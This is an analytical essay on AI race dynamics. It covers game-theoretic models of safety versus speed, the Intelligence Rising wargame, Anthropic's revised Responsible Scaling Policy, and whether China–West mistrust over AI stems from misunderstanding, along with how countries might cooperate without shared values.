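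Nobody knows how decisive a race to AGI would be, and Emery-Xu and colleagues admit that decisiveness is hard to measure. They warn that hype about rapid, certain progress can itself raise the risk, because states act on how decisive they believe the race to be. The race narrative encourages high estimates of both decisiveness and enmity, since it portrays a small lead as decisive and second place as a defeat.

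Their historical cases are suggestive but do not test the model. They argue that the United States built so many missiles because it thought it was behind, and that the Soviet Union might have prevented this by credibly revealing how few it had. South Africa, by contrast, secretly assembled its first nuclear weapon in 1979 and had made five more by 1990 without setting off a race. Both cases fit the model, but they were picked to illustrate it, and building a thousand missiles is not skimping on safety in the sense the model describes.

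Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider races in which the loser can cause a disaster, since a state may run dangerous tests and still come second. Both states then take less care, because each depends partly on the other's precautions and benefits less from its own. In another version of the model, some states are less concerned about disasters than others. The researchers suggest that autocracies are like this, and find that a democracy would take less care when racing an autocracy than when racing another democracy. The people who played the Chinese government in Intelligence Rising did not share this assumption about autocracies.

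*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) adds a choice of timing, letting states use a risky technology at once or wait until they understand it better. A state that is behind will usually wait if it is only moderately hostile to the leader, or too weak to have much chance of winning. A bitter rival that is fairly close behind will gamble on using the technology at once. In that case, the shared danger falls if the rival catches up, so a lead does not always improve safety.

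They also find that safety research can reduce risk by less than one would expect, and can sometimes increase it. This is because states that had avoided a very risky version of a technology may start to use it once it becomes somewhat safer.

### Intelligence Rising

The role-playing game Intelligence Rising gives some idea of how people might behave in a real crisis. It began in 2018 as a loosely structured exercise, and its makers gave it firmer rules the following year. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, by Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin of Cambridge and two colleagues, draws on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024.

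According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), the game typically has four teams, which play governments such as the United States and China and companies such as OpenAI and DeepSeek. A full game lasts four to five hours. Gruetzemacher, who teaches at Wichita State University, told Axios that attempts to make it much shorter had not worked. The game also has an online version, but its makers find in-person games more instructive.

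Races in the game tend to be destabilising. Players often make international agreements but struggle to keep them robust. Cybersecurity matters a great deal because a team can steal what it has not managed to build. An unexpected crisis can also change the course of the game. Some games ended in war, which the 2013 model does not include. In that model, a team that chooses complete safety and wins faces no further danger.

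The findings are the judgements of the three people who led most of the games, although they had an independent party question them in a structured way. They did not compare these games with ones in which the teams had no rivals, so they cannot say how much of the recklessness came from competition. The rules also made everyone a competitor from the start. The game is better evidence of how a race might go wrong than of how likely a race is.

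### Racing without a reason to race

Neither the equations nor the game includes Grace's point that speed may not benefit even the racers. She imagines a room of chess champions playing fiercely when all the prizes are for checkers. They are playing chess, but they are not in a chess tournament, so playing chess is a bad strategy for anyone who wants a prize.

This matters because people use the race to justify imposing large risks on everyone else and giving up on persuading rivals to slow down. Both justifications hold only if hurrying really is the best way for each company to serve its own interests, so that no rival could be talked out of it. Showing that companies are hurrying is not enough to establish that.

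The 2013 model can illustrate her point. If two teams with μ = 1 have a true enmity of 0.5 but both wrongly believe it is 1, they will choose safety levels of 0.5, when complete safety would have suited them both better. Each team's expected payoff is then 0.375 instead of 0.75. A team that saw its mistake could do slightly better by raising its safety level to 0.7, even if the other team changed nothing. These teams are racing even though the incentives do not reward it. They need better information about what they stand to lose, whereas two teams whose enmity really was 1 would need a binding agreement.

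Grace's argument is stronger for AGI itself than for the years before it. A company that releases a better model this spring may win customers, investors and staff from slower rivals by the summer, whatever AGI eventually does to its owners. An executive could therefore agree with everything Grace says about the Trojan horse and still be afraid to slow down.

### Anthropic and the promise to pause

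In September 2023 the American AI company Anthropic first published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out levels of capability and the safeguards each would require. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level.

Anthropic hoped that other companies would copy the policy, in what it called a "race to the top", and to some extent they did. Announcing the policy's third version, Anthropic (2026) wrote that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks within months, and that the policy's ideas had helped to shape laws in California, New York and the European Union. Competition also did not prevent Anthropic, a leading company, from adding precautions. In May 2025 it turned on stricter safeguards for some of its own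 models, mainly to stop people with modest resources from using them to make chemical or biological weapons, and it says the cost was reasonable.

The third version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on February 24 and dropped the unilateral commitment to pause. It calls the difficulty a collective action problem, because the total risk depends on what all developers do. If one developer stopped to improve its safeguards while others continued without strong ones, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this situation "has not yet arisen", but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

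The announcement gives three further reasons. Tests had proved too ambiguous to show whether a model had crossed a threshold, which made it harder to persuade others to act. The political climate had turned against regulation. And one company might be unable to achieve the strictest safeguards alone. Anthropic cited a RAND report which found that protecting a model against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

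Elsewhere the company put more weight on competition from its rivals. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". In a statement to Business Insider, reported by Firstpost, Anthropic cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. The heads of both Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no AI company could slow down alone without action from regulators.

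Anthropic has replaced the old promise with a distinction between what it will do regardless of others and what it thinks the whole industry should do. It publishes safety goals and grades its own progress towards them, but does not treat them as hard commitments. It also promises to report on its models' risks every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances. By the end of May 2026, Anthropic had issued three more versions of the policy.

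Many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its word. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports that some of them now consider such commitments worthless and ask why any other company should make a promise that Anthropic could not keep.

The decision is good evidence that competition weakens promises about safety, since the company said so itself. It is weaker evidence that competition has made models less safe, because Anthropic gave up a promise about future conduct and said it would maintain or improve its existing safeguards. Companies also have a motive to blame their rivals, because that sounds better than saying a promise had become too burdensome to keep. Two of the reasons in the announcement, the ambiguous tests and the difficulty of stopping state hackers, would be serious problems even for a company with no rivals. Neither the announcement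 nor the introduction to the new policy mentions China. They describe competition between developers, and several of the leading ones are American.

Whether a careful company makes the world less safe by stopping alone depends on how its rivals respond. Armstrong and colleagues do not discuss what happens if one team promises complete safety, but one can work it out from their model. Two bitter rivals with μ = 1 would normally both choose a safety level of 0.5. If one promises complete safety and the other believes it, the other's best response is to raise its own level to about 0.82. The chance of disaster then falls from 50% to about 12%. The careful team also does better for itself, because its AI is certain to be safe when it wins, even though it wins only a third of the time.

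The result is different if the rival takes no precautions regardless of what the careful team does. If the careful team then goes from half safety to complete safety, it is certain to lose, and the chance of disaster rises from 94% to 100%. Anthropic said it feared this kind of situation. It also worried that it would lose its influence over safety research, which the model leaves out. But by the company's own account, rivals adopted similar policies within months in 2023, which looks more like the case in which others respond.

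Anthropic has kept a conditional version of its promise. It says it will follow its recommendations for the industry when it can be confident that the other relevant developers are doing the same. Armstrong and colleagues had suggested agreements of roughly this kind as a way out of the trap. To rely on such an agreement, a company needs a way to check what its rivals do, and Chinese and American developers would probably need their governments' help with that.

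## How much of the mistrust between China and the West is misunderstanding?

Developers in China and the United States can hardly agree on safety precautions while each side suspects the other of bad faith. In their 2020 paper on cross-cultural cooperation, Ó hÉigeartaigh and four colleagues concluded that commentators are too quick to blame this suspicion on clashing values, and that people in China and the West often misunderstand each other.

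### Five authors and a workshop

Ó hÉigeartaigh and Jess Whittlestone contributed equally to the paper. Their co-authors were Yang Liu of the Leverhulme Centre, Yi Zeng of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and Zhe Liu of Peking University. All but Whittlestone also belonged to the China-UK Research Centre for AI Ethics and Governance in Beijing.

Zhe Liu had already spoken about how trust in AI differs between cultures. At a session in May 2018, he warned that basing the discussion on science fiction was dangerous, according to Digital Watch's *Building trust for beneficial AI* (2018). Zeng has since become one of the leaders of China's AI safety institute, founded in June 2025. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), published by MIRI, an American nonprofit that studies the risks of superintelligence, also quotes a briefing he gave to the UN Security Council.

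The paper came out of an invitation-only workshop held in Cambridge in July 2019. The participants came from Cambridge, Bath, Peking, Fudan, Hong Kong and Keio universities, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the Berggruen Institute's China centre. One aim was to connect existing efforts at dialogue between China and the West, according to *Cross-Cultural Trust for Beneficial AI*, the announcement from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER).

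The workshop followed the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants use what they hear but not reveal who said it. This probably made people franker. Several participants knew of meetings on the geopolitics of Chinese AI from which the organisers had excluded Chinese participants. Readers cannot check these reports, since they do not know who made them or which meetings they concerned. The authors also warn that the group did not represent the full range of opinion in any region.

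### The exact claim

The authors argue that misunderstandings do more to undermine trust, "relative to fundamental disagreements, than is often supposed". They are claiming that people underestimate the role of misunderstanding, which could be true even if disagreement matters more. For example, if most people thought misunderstanding caused a tenth of the mistrust and it really caused a third, the authors would be right, although disagreement might still cause the other two thirds.

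Some readers soon turned this into a bolder claim. In its summary of the paper, *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* (2020) describes misunderstanding and mistrust as often more of a barrier than differences in ethical principles. *The Short Anthropological Guide to the Study of Ethical AI* (2020) calls them "often the main barriers". The original claim is easier to defend but still hard to test, because nobody has measured either what people suppose or what causes the mistrust.

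Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues give examples of misunderstanding on both sides. They write that Chinese observers tend to equate the West with the United States and so miss how much American and European ideas of privacy differ. Westerners are further hampered because few of them read Chinese. In 2017, for example, the technology company Tencent helped produce a book on AI strategy that discussed ethics and governance at length, but it received little attention in English.

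The examples can show that particular misunderstandings exist. To find out how much they contribute to the mistrust, someone would have to correct them and see whether trust improved.

### Data privacy

Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues argue that many Westerners overgeneralize when they assume that China has looser controls on personal data than the United States or Europe because Chinese culture values privacy less. They cite actions by Chinese regulators in 2019. In November the Ministry of Public Security banned 100 apps that failed to meet privacy standards, and it investigated 683 over the year. In December another ministry published a list of 41 apps that had to change how they handled data.

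Later law has strengthened their case. Americans who think that Chinese companies can do as they like with personal data are mistaken. China's Personal Information Protection Law, which took effect in November 2021, requires companies to have a legal basis, such as consent, before they use personal data. Since June 2025, Chinese rules have also barred companies from making a face scan the only way to verify identity when another method would do. Gabbott found in 2023 that the United States had no federal law covering all types of personal data, and that only a handful of states had comprehensive laws.

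But the ministry that banned those 100 apps also runs China's police. The 2021 law applies to government bodies in principle, but it lets them withhold notice from people when it would interfere with their duties. In July 2025 China introduced a state-run online identity service, officially voluntary, that lets people prove their identity without giving their names to each website, though the government still knows who they are.

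So the common Western belief combines an error about companies with a fairly accurate view of the state. Better information would correct the error but would probably not reassure people who mainly worry about government surveillance. The authors allow for this, writing that meaningful differences over privacy exist and that people have oversimplified them.

### The social credit system

The social credit system is the paper's clearest case of a Western misunderstanding. Western politicians and journalists have often described it as a single programme that gives every Chinese citizen a score for good behaviour. Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues cite scholars who describe it as a loose collection of separate schemes, with most scores coming from financial institutions. Many measures target fraud and corruption in local government. Other researchers they cite point out that blacklists and widespread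 surveillance exist in democracies too.

This correction has held up. In March 2025 China's leadership issued 23 guidelines for improving the social credit system. They call for more unified rules and cover government bodies and businesses as well as individuals, but they did not create a national score that rises and falls with each citizen's conduct.

The real social credit system can still be harsh. Chinese courts blacklist people who have not obeyed judgments against them, often over debts, and bar them from buying plane tickets or seats on many high-speed trains. One article the authors cite on the misunderstanding, by Simina Mistreanu in the *Washington Post*, calls fears about the system "probably overblown" in its title but adds that "it will still be chilling". The authors also expect there to be genuine reasons for concern, now and in the future.

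### Government spending on AI

According to the paper, widely reported American figures for Chinese public investment in AI research may have been wrong by a factor of about ten. Its source is a 2019 study by Ashwin Acharya and Zachary Arnold of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, who estimated that the Chinese government had spent a few billion dollars on AI research in 2018, while others had spoken of tens of billions.

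The larger figures probably come from adding up announced spending totals as if they were research budgets. Chinese officials often announce these totals as targets, which may include private money and cover many years. For example, Global Trade Alert's *China State Council released plan to nurture artificial intelligence (AI) industry* also lists a plan by the city of Tianjin that promised $14 billion to the industry, more than Acharya and Arnold's estimate for the whole country in a year.

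The correction is now out of date as a guide to the size of China's AI effort. In January 2025 Chinese state investors set up a national AI fund of about 60 billion yuan, or $8 billion. The next month the technology company Alibaba promised to spend at least 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years. Neither sum measures government research spending, so neither refutes the 2019 estimate, but it would be misleading to quote that estimate as evidence that China spends little on AI today. The same confusion between research grants, investment funds and company spending could now lead people to overestimate or underestimate China's effort.

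### Shared principles

In 2019 the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence published the Beijing AI Principles, which call for AI to respect "human privacy, dignity, freedom, autonomy and rights". Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues find that these principles overlap substantially with those written in other countries. A Chinese government committee issued eight principles the same year, including fairness, respect for privacy, and security and controllability. Neither document rejects Western ideas of rights.

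This is weaker evidence than it seems, because people can agree on a word and mean different things by it. The authors themselves warn that countries may interpret the same principles differently, or disagree about whether privacy or security should take priority when they conflict. *Lost in Translation* (2026) reports similar concerns from its participants, many of whom said that common AI ethics frameworks don't carry over to other places because they rest on particular cultural assumptions about harm and fairness.

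Governments can also ignore principles they have endorsed. Gabbott, who is sympathetic to the paper, observes that China's use of AI to watch minorities shows how far the country is from putting the Beijing principles fully into practice. Someone who reads only the documents might therefore overestimate, rather than underestimate, how much the two sides agree.

### "A primary" or "the world's primary"?

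The paper's best-known example concerns a few words in China's 2017 AI plan. According to Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues, the original set the goal of becoming "a primary AI innovation center of the world" by 2030. DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), by four specialists on Chinese technology policy, has "the world's primary AI innovation center". That November, Eric Schmidt, the former executive chairman of Google, told an audience that by 2030 the Chinese would "dominate the industries of AI", and added that their government had said so.

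The authors took their version from workshop participants and from Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister. In *Understanding the AI Challenge to Humanity* (2019), Fu actually wrote "a major innovation center" and stressed that China did not want to be the only one.

The Chinese phrase is 世界主要人工智能创新中心, which is word for word "world main AI innovation centre". The disputed word, 主要 (*zhǔyào*), can mean "main", "major" or "primary". Chinese has no equivalent of "a" and "the", so an English translator has to decide whether China wants to be the main centre or one of several.

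Near the beginning, the plan uses 世界主要 in a phrase about rich countries that were making AI a national strategy, which DigiChina translated as "the world's major developed countries". There 主要 plainly describes several countries, so the same words need not single out China's centre. "A major world centre for AI innovation" is therefore a safer translation than "the world's primary" centre, though both readings are possible.

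Even Chinese state outlets have worded the goal differently in English. The government's own summary, *China issues guideline on artificial intelligence development* (2017), uses "a global innovation center". A day later, in *China aims to build leading AI industry by 2030*, published by the state broadcaster CGTN, Wang (2017) wrote that China expected to be "the world's premier AI innovation center". The article drew partly on Reuters, so the phrase may have come from abroad, but CGTN published it before DigiChina's translation appeared. Xinhua's *China accelerates AI development to build AI innovation center* (2024) uses both "a major global" and "the world's major" centre.

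The stronger reading is still common outside China. The OECD's *National New Generation AI Plan*, an entry in a database of national policies, uses "the primary center", and the Jamestown Foundation's *Xi Bids for Global Leadership at 2026 World AI Conference* uses "world's primary". Global Trade Alert's summary gives the goal as being "unquestioned world leader", which goes well beyond any defensible translation.

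### How much the translation matters

The plan is ambitious even in DigiChina's softer translation. The State Council calls AI "a new focus of international competition" and wants China to gain a first-mover advantage. By 2030, Chinese AI theory, technology and applications should reach "world-leading levels", and China should occupy the "commanding heights" of AI. The plan also covers national defence and the sharing of technology between civilian and military users.

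Fu's English article leaves out part of China's 2030 goal. The Chinese text of the speech it was based on, *傅莹在创新经济论坛上关于人工智能的发言* (Fu 2020), includes reaching a world-leading level overall, while the English article mentions only the innovation centre. Fu also added the words for "one of" when explaining the goal in the Chinese speech, which suggests that its wording could have been ambiguous to Chinese listeners too.

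Schmidt's conclusion does not follow from either translation, because a country can be the primary centre of innovation in an industry without dominating it. His larger error was to infer domination from leadership, and a better translation might not have prevented it. Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues are fairly cautious about the example. They write that the change in wording is "not substantial in one sense", though it carries important connotations.

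The events that followed are a rough test of their diagnosis. Fu explained the supposed misreading at a forum near Beijing in November 2019, in a session where Schmidt also spoke. Schmidt was then leading the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which declared in its 2021 report that "we must win the AI competition". Nobody knows how far he accepted Fu's explanation, but he had the chance to hear it from a former Chinese vice minister, and it did not noticeably change the commission's view of China.

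The plan is a poor guide to current policy. China's more recent AI+ policy, as translated by Georgetown's CSET, sets targets for adoption, such as a penetration rate above 70% for new smart devices and AI agents by 2027.

### Mistrust that rests on knowledge

The main objection to the paper is that much of the mistrust comes from real conflicts of interest and from governments' actions. Chinese authorities have used AI to track Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority in the Xinjiang region. In 2022 the UN human rights office concluded that China's detention of Uyghurs and other Muslims there may amount to crimes against humanity. Someone who learns more about Xinjiang is likely to trust the Chinese government less.

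Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues mention the tracking of Uyghurs only in a list of controversies that may add to mistrust, alongside American uses of AI in immigration control and criminal justice. They examine the social credit system at much greater length. This is a weakness in a paper about the causes of mistrust, because social credit is the case in which Western critics had made mistakes.

They also treat better understanding as a first step towards greater trust. As evidence that the West has struggled to understand China, they cite repeated failures to predict its "liberalization (or lack thereof)". But some misunderstandings have made people too trusting. Many Western politicians expected China to become more liberal as it grew richer, and correcting that mistake would have given them less confidence in Beijing.

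China's mistrust of the West also has solid grounds. American limits on chip sales are meant to slow China's progress in AI, and officials in Beijing understand this. When the US secretary of state, Antony Blinken, visited in June 2023, the senior diplomat Wang Yi blamed the tension on Washington's "wrong perception" of China, according to Gabbott. Wang also demanded that the United States stop suppressing China's technological development. Only the first complaint is about misunderstanding, and it is a convenient one for a government to make because it faults the critic's perception.

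Analysts who stress rivalry expect such conflicts to deepen. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a cycle in which the United States takes harsher measures to protect its lead and a cornered China looks for leverage, possibly in the Taiwan Strait. Both governments could behave this way even if they understood each other perfectly, because each would still have to worry that the other's intentions might change.

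The paper concedes much to this view. It says that "deep and fundamental disagreements across regions will remain on a range of issues", including the relationship between the individual and the state and how closely the civilian and military sectors work together. It calls it naive to assume that China and the West can share every major ethical principle. It also acknowledges that power and political tension are probably significant barriers, but leaves most of their analysis to others.

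With those concessions, the paper is right that Westerners believed false things about social credit and Chinese privacy rules, and that some of those beliefs made China seem more alien than it is. The bolder claim, that misunderstanding is the main cause of mistrust, has little support. An accurate account of privacy and social credit removes some of the fear but not the concern about state power. On Xinjiang and chip controls, the two sides mostly understand each other.

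Relations have worsened despite attempts since 2019 to clear up misunderstandings. The Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University, which Fu founded, has held talks on AI with the Brookings Institution in Washington since October 2019. CISS counts 14 rounds of talks and three reports on AI terminology. Relations might have been even worse without them. But at the Paris AI summit in 2025, Fu said that few people saw much promise in cooperation between the two countries, and she blamed geopolitical tension, according to CISS's *Fu Ying's Remarks on AI Safety and Governance*.

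A reader can reject the diagnosis and still accept some of the recommendations, such as better translation and more academic exchange. Richard Weitz of the Hudson Institute, writing for China-US Focus in June 2024, saw "wide divergences" between American and Chinese preferences on AI, but still thought that talks led by nongovernmental organisations would do more for security than official meetings.

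### Prejudice

Kerry McInerney, another Cambridge researcher, sees racism as part of the problem. In a 2021 essay for the AI Now Institute, an American research group that studies the power of technology companies, McInerney argued that talk of an AI arms race draws on a long history of Western hostility to Asians. McInerney worked at the university's Centre for Gender Studies at the time and wrote under the name Kerry Mackereth.

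The argument begins with European colonialism. By the mid-nineteenth century, many Europeans treated machines as a measure of how civilised a people was, and used their technical lead to justify ruling others. If technology marks the superior civilisation, losing a technological lead threatens a country's claim to superiority as well as its income and security. McInerney thinks this makes AI especially sensitive, because people have also used ideas about intelligence to rank races.

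McInerney connects the fear of China to the "Yellow Peril", an old Western image of Asian people as a threat to Western civilisation. A related stereotype presents Asian workers as machine-like, unfeeling and suited to repetitive labour. The essay also criticises the political scientist Samuel Huntington's idea of a "clash of civilizations". Countries can compromise over trade or territory, but they have nothing to negotiate if one sees the other's existence as the threat.

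American officials have sometimes spoken in these terms. In 2019 Kiron Skinner, the State Department's director of policy planning, described China as the first "great power competitor that is not Caucasian". Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues cite her remark as adversarial rhetoric. It is also historically wrong, since the United States fought Japan in the Second World War. Such language has persisted. *Discourse About the AI Race is Devolving into Clash of Civilizations Nonsense* (Povolny, 2025) quotes Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of the defence software company Palantir, telling analysts that "we are at war with China". The AI Now Institute's *China in Global Tech Discourse* gives the call for "clean networks" free of Chinese technology as an example of hygiene used as an anti-Chinese metaphor.

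Suspicion of the Chinese state also seems to have spread to people who do not represent it. Gabbott cites a 2021 survey of nearly 2,000 scientists, in which more than 42% of those of Chinese descent in the United States felt that the government had racially profiled them. The survey measured the scientists' experiences, not officials' intentions.

If McInerney is right, better translations and accurate spending figures will not be enough to overcome the mistrust. A person who already sees China as a menace will tend to believe the most alarming translation and forget the correction. This could help explain why the myth of a single social credit score has lasted so long after scholars refuted it.

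However, people can exaggerate a threat without being prejudiced. Americans overestimated the Soviet Union at least as badly during the missile-gap scare, and anti-Asian racism had little to do with it. American alarm over Japanese technology in the 1980s fits McInerney's account better, because Japan was a democracy and an ally. The argument also explains less about why people in China distrust the United States. It probably explains the tone of the race narrative and the readiness to suspect Chinese scientists better than it explains the rivalry itself.

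In the essay, McInerney condemns the violent persecution of Uyghurs, calls concern about Chinese surveillance urgent and necessary, and does not use the charge of racism to excuse Beijing. McInerney asks how critics can criticise the Chinese government's policies without treating the state, the people and the civilisation as one thing. The distinction matters most in Xinjiang, where the people under surveillance are themselves Chinese citizens.

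## Can countries cooperate on AI without sharing values?

Even with perfect translations, China and the West would still disagree about privacy, surveillance and what individuals owe the state. Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues accept this in their 2020 paper and explain how the two sides could cooperate anyway. They want countries to seek global agreement only where it is needed, and to look for practical rules that each country can accept for its own reasons.

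### Which matters need a global rule

Countries can regulate much of AI differently without harming one another, and the Cambridge critics give health care as an example. Different cultures may weigh the same trade-offs differently, so separate standards may be necessary as well as tolerable. The critics also want to stop one or two nations from imposing their values on everyone else. The Chinese government committee that issued eight AI principles in 2019 took a similar position, calling for a broad international consensus "with full respect for each country's principles and practices".

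Some uses of AI need common rules. A search engine or a self-driving car from one country may have to operate under another country's laws. Armed forces that automate targeting may each gain an advantage while making accidental war more likely for all of them.

Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues don't settle which issues require international agreement, but their examples suggest a rough test. A country needs other countries' agreement when its choices could seriously harm people abroad, or when it would hold back only if its rivals did too. A French hospital can use a diagnostic program that Chinese regulators would reject without making anyone in China worse off, but an automated air defence system that shoots down a foreign aircraft by mistake could start a war.

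This narrows the task but leaves the hardest part, because countries often have the most to gain from cheating on the matters that most need a global rule. Governments also disagree about which matters are domestic. Beijing treats surveillance in Xinjiang as an internal affair, while many Western governments consider it a violation of universal rights. The authors recognise this difficulty and write that drawing the line will itself take cooperation.

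### Agreeing on a rule but not on the reasons

The authors borrow an idea from the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein to show that practical agreement can come before agreement on principles. In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, Sunstein (1995) observed that people in a legal dispute often agree on the result, and on a fairly narrow reason for it, without agreeing on fundamental principles. When they disagree about something abstract, they turn to something more specific. For example, judges may all find a prison sentence too harsh even though some think punishment should deter crime and others think it should give criminals what they deserve.

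The same thing could happen with a rule that only a human may decide to use nuclear weapons, which Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping endorsed in November 2024. Both governments can accept a narrow reason for it, such as the danger that a faulty machine will mistake a harmless radar signal for an attack, without agreeing on whether a machine may ever kill a person or when a nuclear strike would be right. A wider rule would have divided them. In 2018 China supported a ban on using fully autonomous weapons on the battlefield, though not on developing or producing them, and the United States opposed a ban.

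The philosopher John Rawls called a related idea an overlapping consensus. In *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus*, Rawls (1987) asked how a democracy could stay united when its citizens hold conflicting religious and moral views that no free government could eliminate. He answered that they could all support the same basic principles of justice from within their own beliefs. The Legal Theory Lexicon (2004), an online guide to legal ideas, gives the example of Catholics who find reasons for those principles in natural law, while secular humanists support them for other reasons.

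An American might defend the nuclear rule by arguing that voters must be able to hold a person responsible for a decision to kill millions. A Chinese official might cite the doctrine that the Communist Party commands the armed forces, which rules out command by a machine. A Confucian might appeal to a ruler's duty to protect the people. Each would have a reason to keep the rule even if they thought the others' reasons were mistaken.

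Sunstein's disputants set their deepest beliefs aside, whereas Rawls's citizens draw on them. This difference affects how long an agreement is likely to last. Rawls distinguished an overlapping consensus, which people support on moral grounds, from a *modus vivendi*, a truce that rests on self-interest and depends on lucky circumstances. Rawls would call the nuclear rule a modus vivendi if Washington accepted it only because it feared a Chinese accident, and Beijing only because it feared an American one.

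Rawls also devised the idea for constitutional democracies, whose citizens already share some democratic traditions, and left relations between states for later work. China and the United States share no such traditions. By his standard, most agreements they could reach on AI would probably be the fragile kind.

Fragile agreements can still be worth having. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting missile defences, largely out of fear of each other. It lasted thirty years, until the United States withdrew. By then the Soviet Union had collapsed and American worries had shifted to smaller states, and Rawls would have expected such a treaty to end in roughly this way.

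Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues cite the Nuclear Weapons Ban Treaty as an agreement that countries reached without first settling their ethical differences. This example is less helpful because no state with nuclear weapons has joined the treaty. The older Non-Proliferation Treaty would have been a better example, since both China and the United States belong to it.

### Are such rules too thin?

The philosopher Pak-Hang Wong doubts that rules of this kind have much moral force. *What Should We Share?* (Wong, 2009) proposes that a norm counts as shared only if others are entitled to condemn a party that breaks it.

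Wong calls a norm "open" if each culture may interpret it in its own way. A government can then describe almost anything as compliance. The obvious remedy is to agree on one meaning and let only the justifications differ. Buddhists, for example, can defend privacy as a protection against greed and other human evils, while Western liberals defend it as a right.

Wong sees a problem here too, because every culture contains rival moral views. In the West, a utilitarian may defend a rule that a believer in strict moral duties rejects. The Confucian, Daoist and Zen traditions in Chinese thought also disagree with each other. People can therefore find reasons against a norm in their own culture as easily as reasons for it, and there is no authority above all cultures to decide which reasons count.

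Negotiators could avoid morality and appeal to practical benefits instead. Wong thinks a norm justified this way is "thin", meaning that it has no real moral content. Suppose critics tell Beijing only that controlling the internet is bad for China. If Beijing ignores them, they can call it incompetent, but they have given up the grounds for calling it morally wrong. Wong adds that practical arguments often treat economic progress as the basic value, which powerful countries can use to disguise an attempt to dominate others.

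Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues agree that it would be worrying if countries settled on a norm for reasons with little moral content, or if one culture used practical arguments to force its values on another. They prefer a norm that several traditions support for substantial reasons of their own. They expect it to be more robust than a norm with a single justification, presumably because it could survive if one of its justifications lost its appeal. As evidence, they cite the philosopher Charles Taylor's discussion of human rights. Buddhism gives the individual a much less special place in the cosmos than Western philosophy does, yet both seem to support the same rights.

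This is a fair answer to Wong's worry about justification. Some Confucians could reject a norm while others sincerely support it, and a treaty does not need every philosopher's consent. But human rights also show that a shared norm may settle little. China signed the main treaty on civil and political rights in 1998 but has never ratified it, and the United States has never ratified the companion treaty on economic and social rights, which it signed in 1977. The norm passes Wong's test, since governments appeal to human rights when they condemn China's conduct in Xinjiang, but Beijing rejects the criticism and nobody can compel it to do otherwise.

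The reply is weakest when someone has to interpret a rule. For example, an AI system might conclude from radar data that missiles are on their way and recommend a nuclear launch, which a president has six minutes to approve. Someone who supports human control for the sake of accountability may be satisfied, because the president can answer for the decision, but someone who supports it to prevent accidents may object that the president had no time to check the machine. The two could sign the same text and discover their disagreement only when they had to apply it.

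Sunstein's judges can leave theory unsettled because a court will decide the next case. Rawls's citizens also live under a constitution that someone has the authority to interpret. China and the United States have no court that both would obey on nuclear command, and neither would let the other inspect its launch systems to see how much they rely on software.

This approach should therefore work best for rules that need little interpretation and whose violations outsiders can see. For example, other countries could fairly easily monitor a promise to give notice before testing unmanned ships near another country's coast. It would be harder to monitor a promise to keep "meaningful" human control over targeting, even if many moral traditions supported it.

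### Experts who persuaded governments

Powerful states may have little reason to accept even a well-designed rule. Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues respond to this problem with the idea of an epistemic community, a network of experts whose shared understanding of a problem can shape what governments do. They cite two 1992 studies by the political scientists Peter Haas and Emanuel Adler.

Haas studied how countries came to protect the ozone layer, which shields the earth from ultraviolet light. In 1974 two chemists warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy it. British scientists reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica in 1985, and two years later governments agreed in Montreal to cut CFC production. Haas credits a community of ecological experts with coordinating national policies. The governments acted before scientists had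 proved what caused the hole, an encouraging precedent for people who want action on AI before its risks are certain.

But ozone was an unusually favourable case for cooperation. Instruments could measure the damage, which threatened every country, and no country expected CFCs to give it military dominance. A few companies made most of the CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, began to support international limits in 1986, when substitutes looked feasible.

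Adler's case, nuclear arms control, is closer to AI because the rivals were enemies and the technology was a weapon. Around 1960, American experts theorised that each superpower would be safer if the other did not fear a surprise attack. They concluded that missile defences could be dangerous, because a country that could block retaliation might be tempted to strike first. The idea reached American officials and, through scientific meetings, Soviet experts. The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, still dismissed the American argument against missile defences in 1967, but his government signed a treaty limiting them in 1972.

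Ó hÉigeartaigh told Gabbott that American and Soviet scientists had kept sharing their views at the Pugwash conferences, a series of meetings on nuclear dangers, even when their governments seemed very unlikely to cooperate. The scientists probably deserve some, but not all, of the credit for the treaty. Missile defences were expensive and worked poorly, and Moscow may have wanted to stop the United States from building better ones. Satellites also let each side count the other's launchers without trusting its word.

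AI lacks several of these advantages. Researchers disagree about how dangerous it is, and many leading researchers work for the companies that a treaty would restrict. Nobody can count AI systems from space. Powerful AI also has no harmless substitute that offers the same benefits, as CFCs did for refrigerator makers. The theory behind the 1972 treaty took more than a decade to lead to an agreement, and experts may not have that long with AI.

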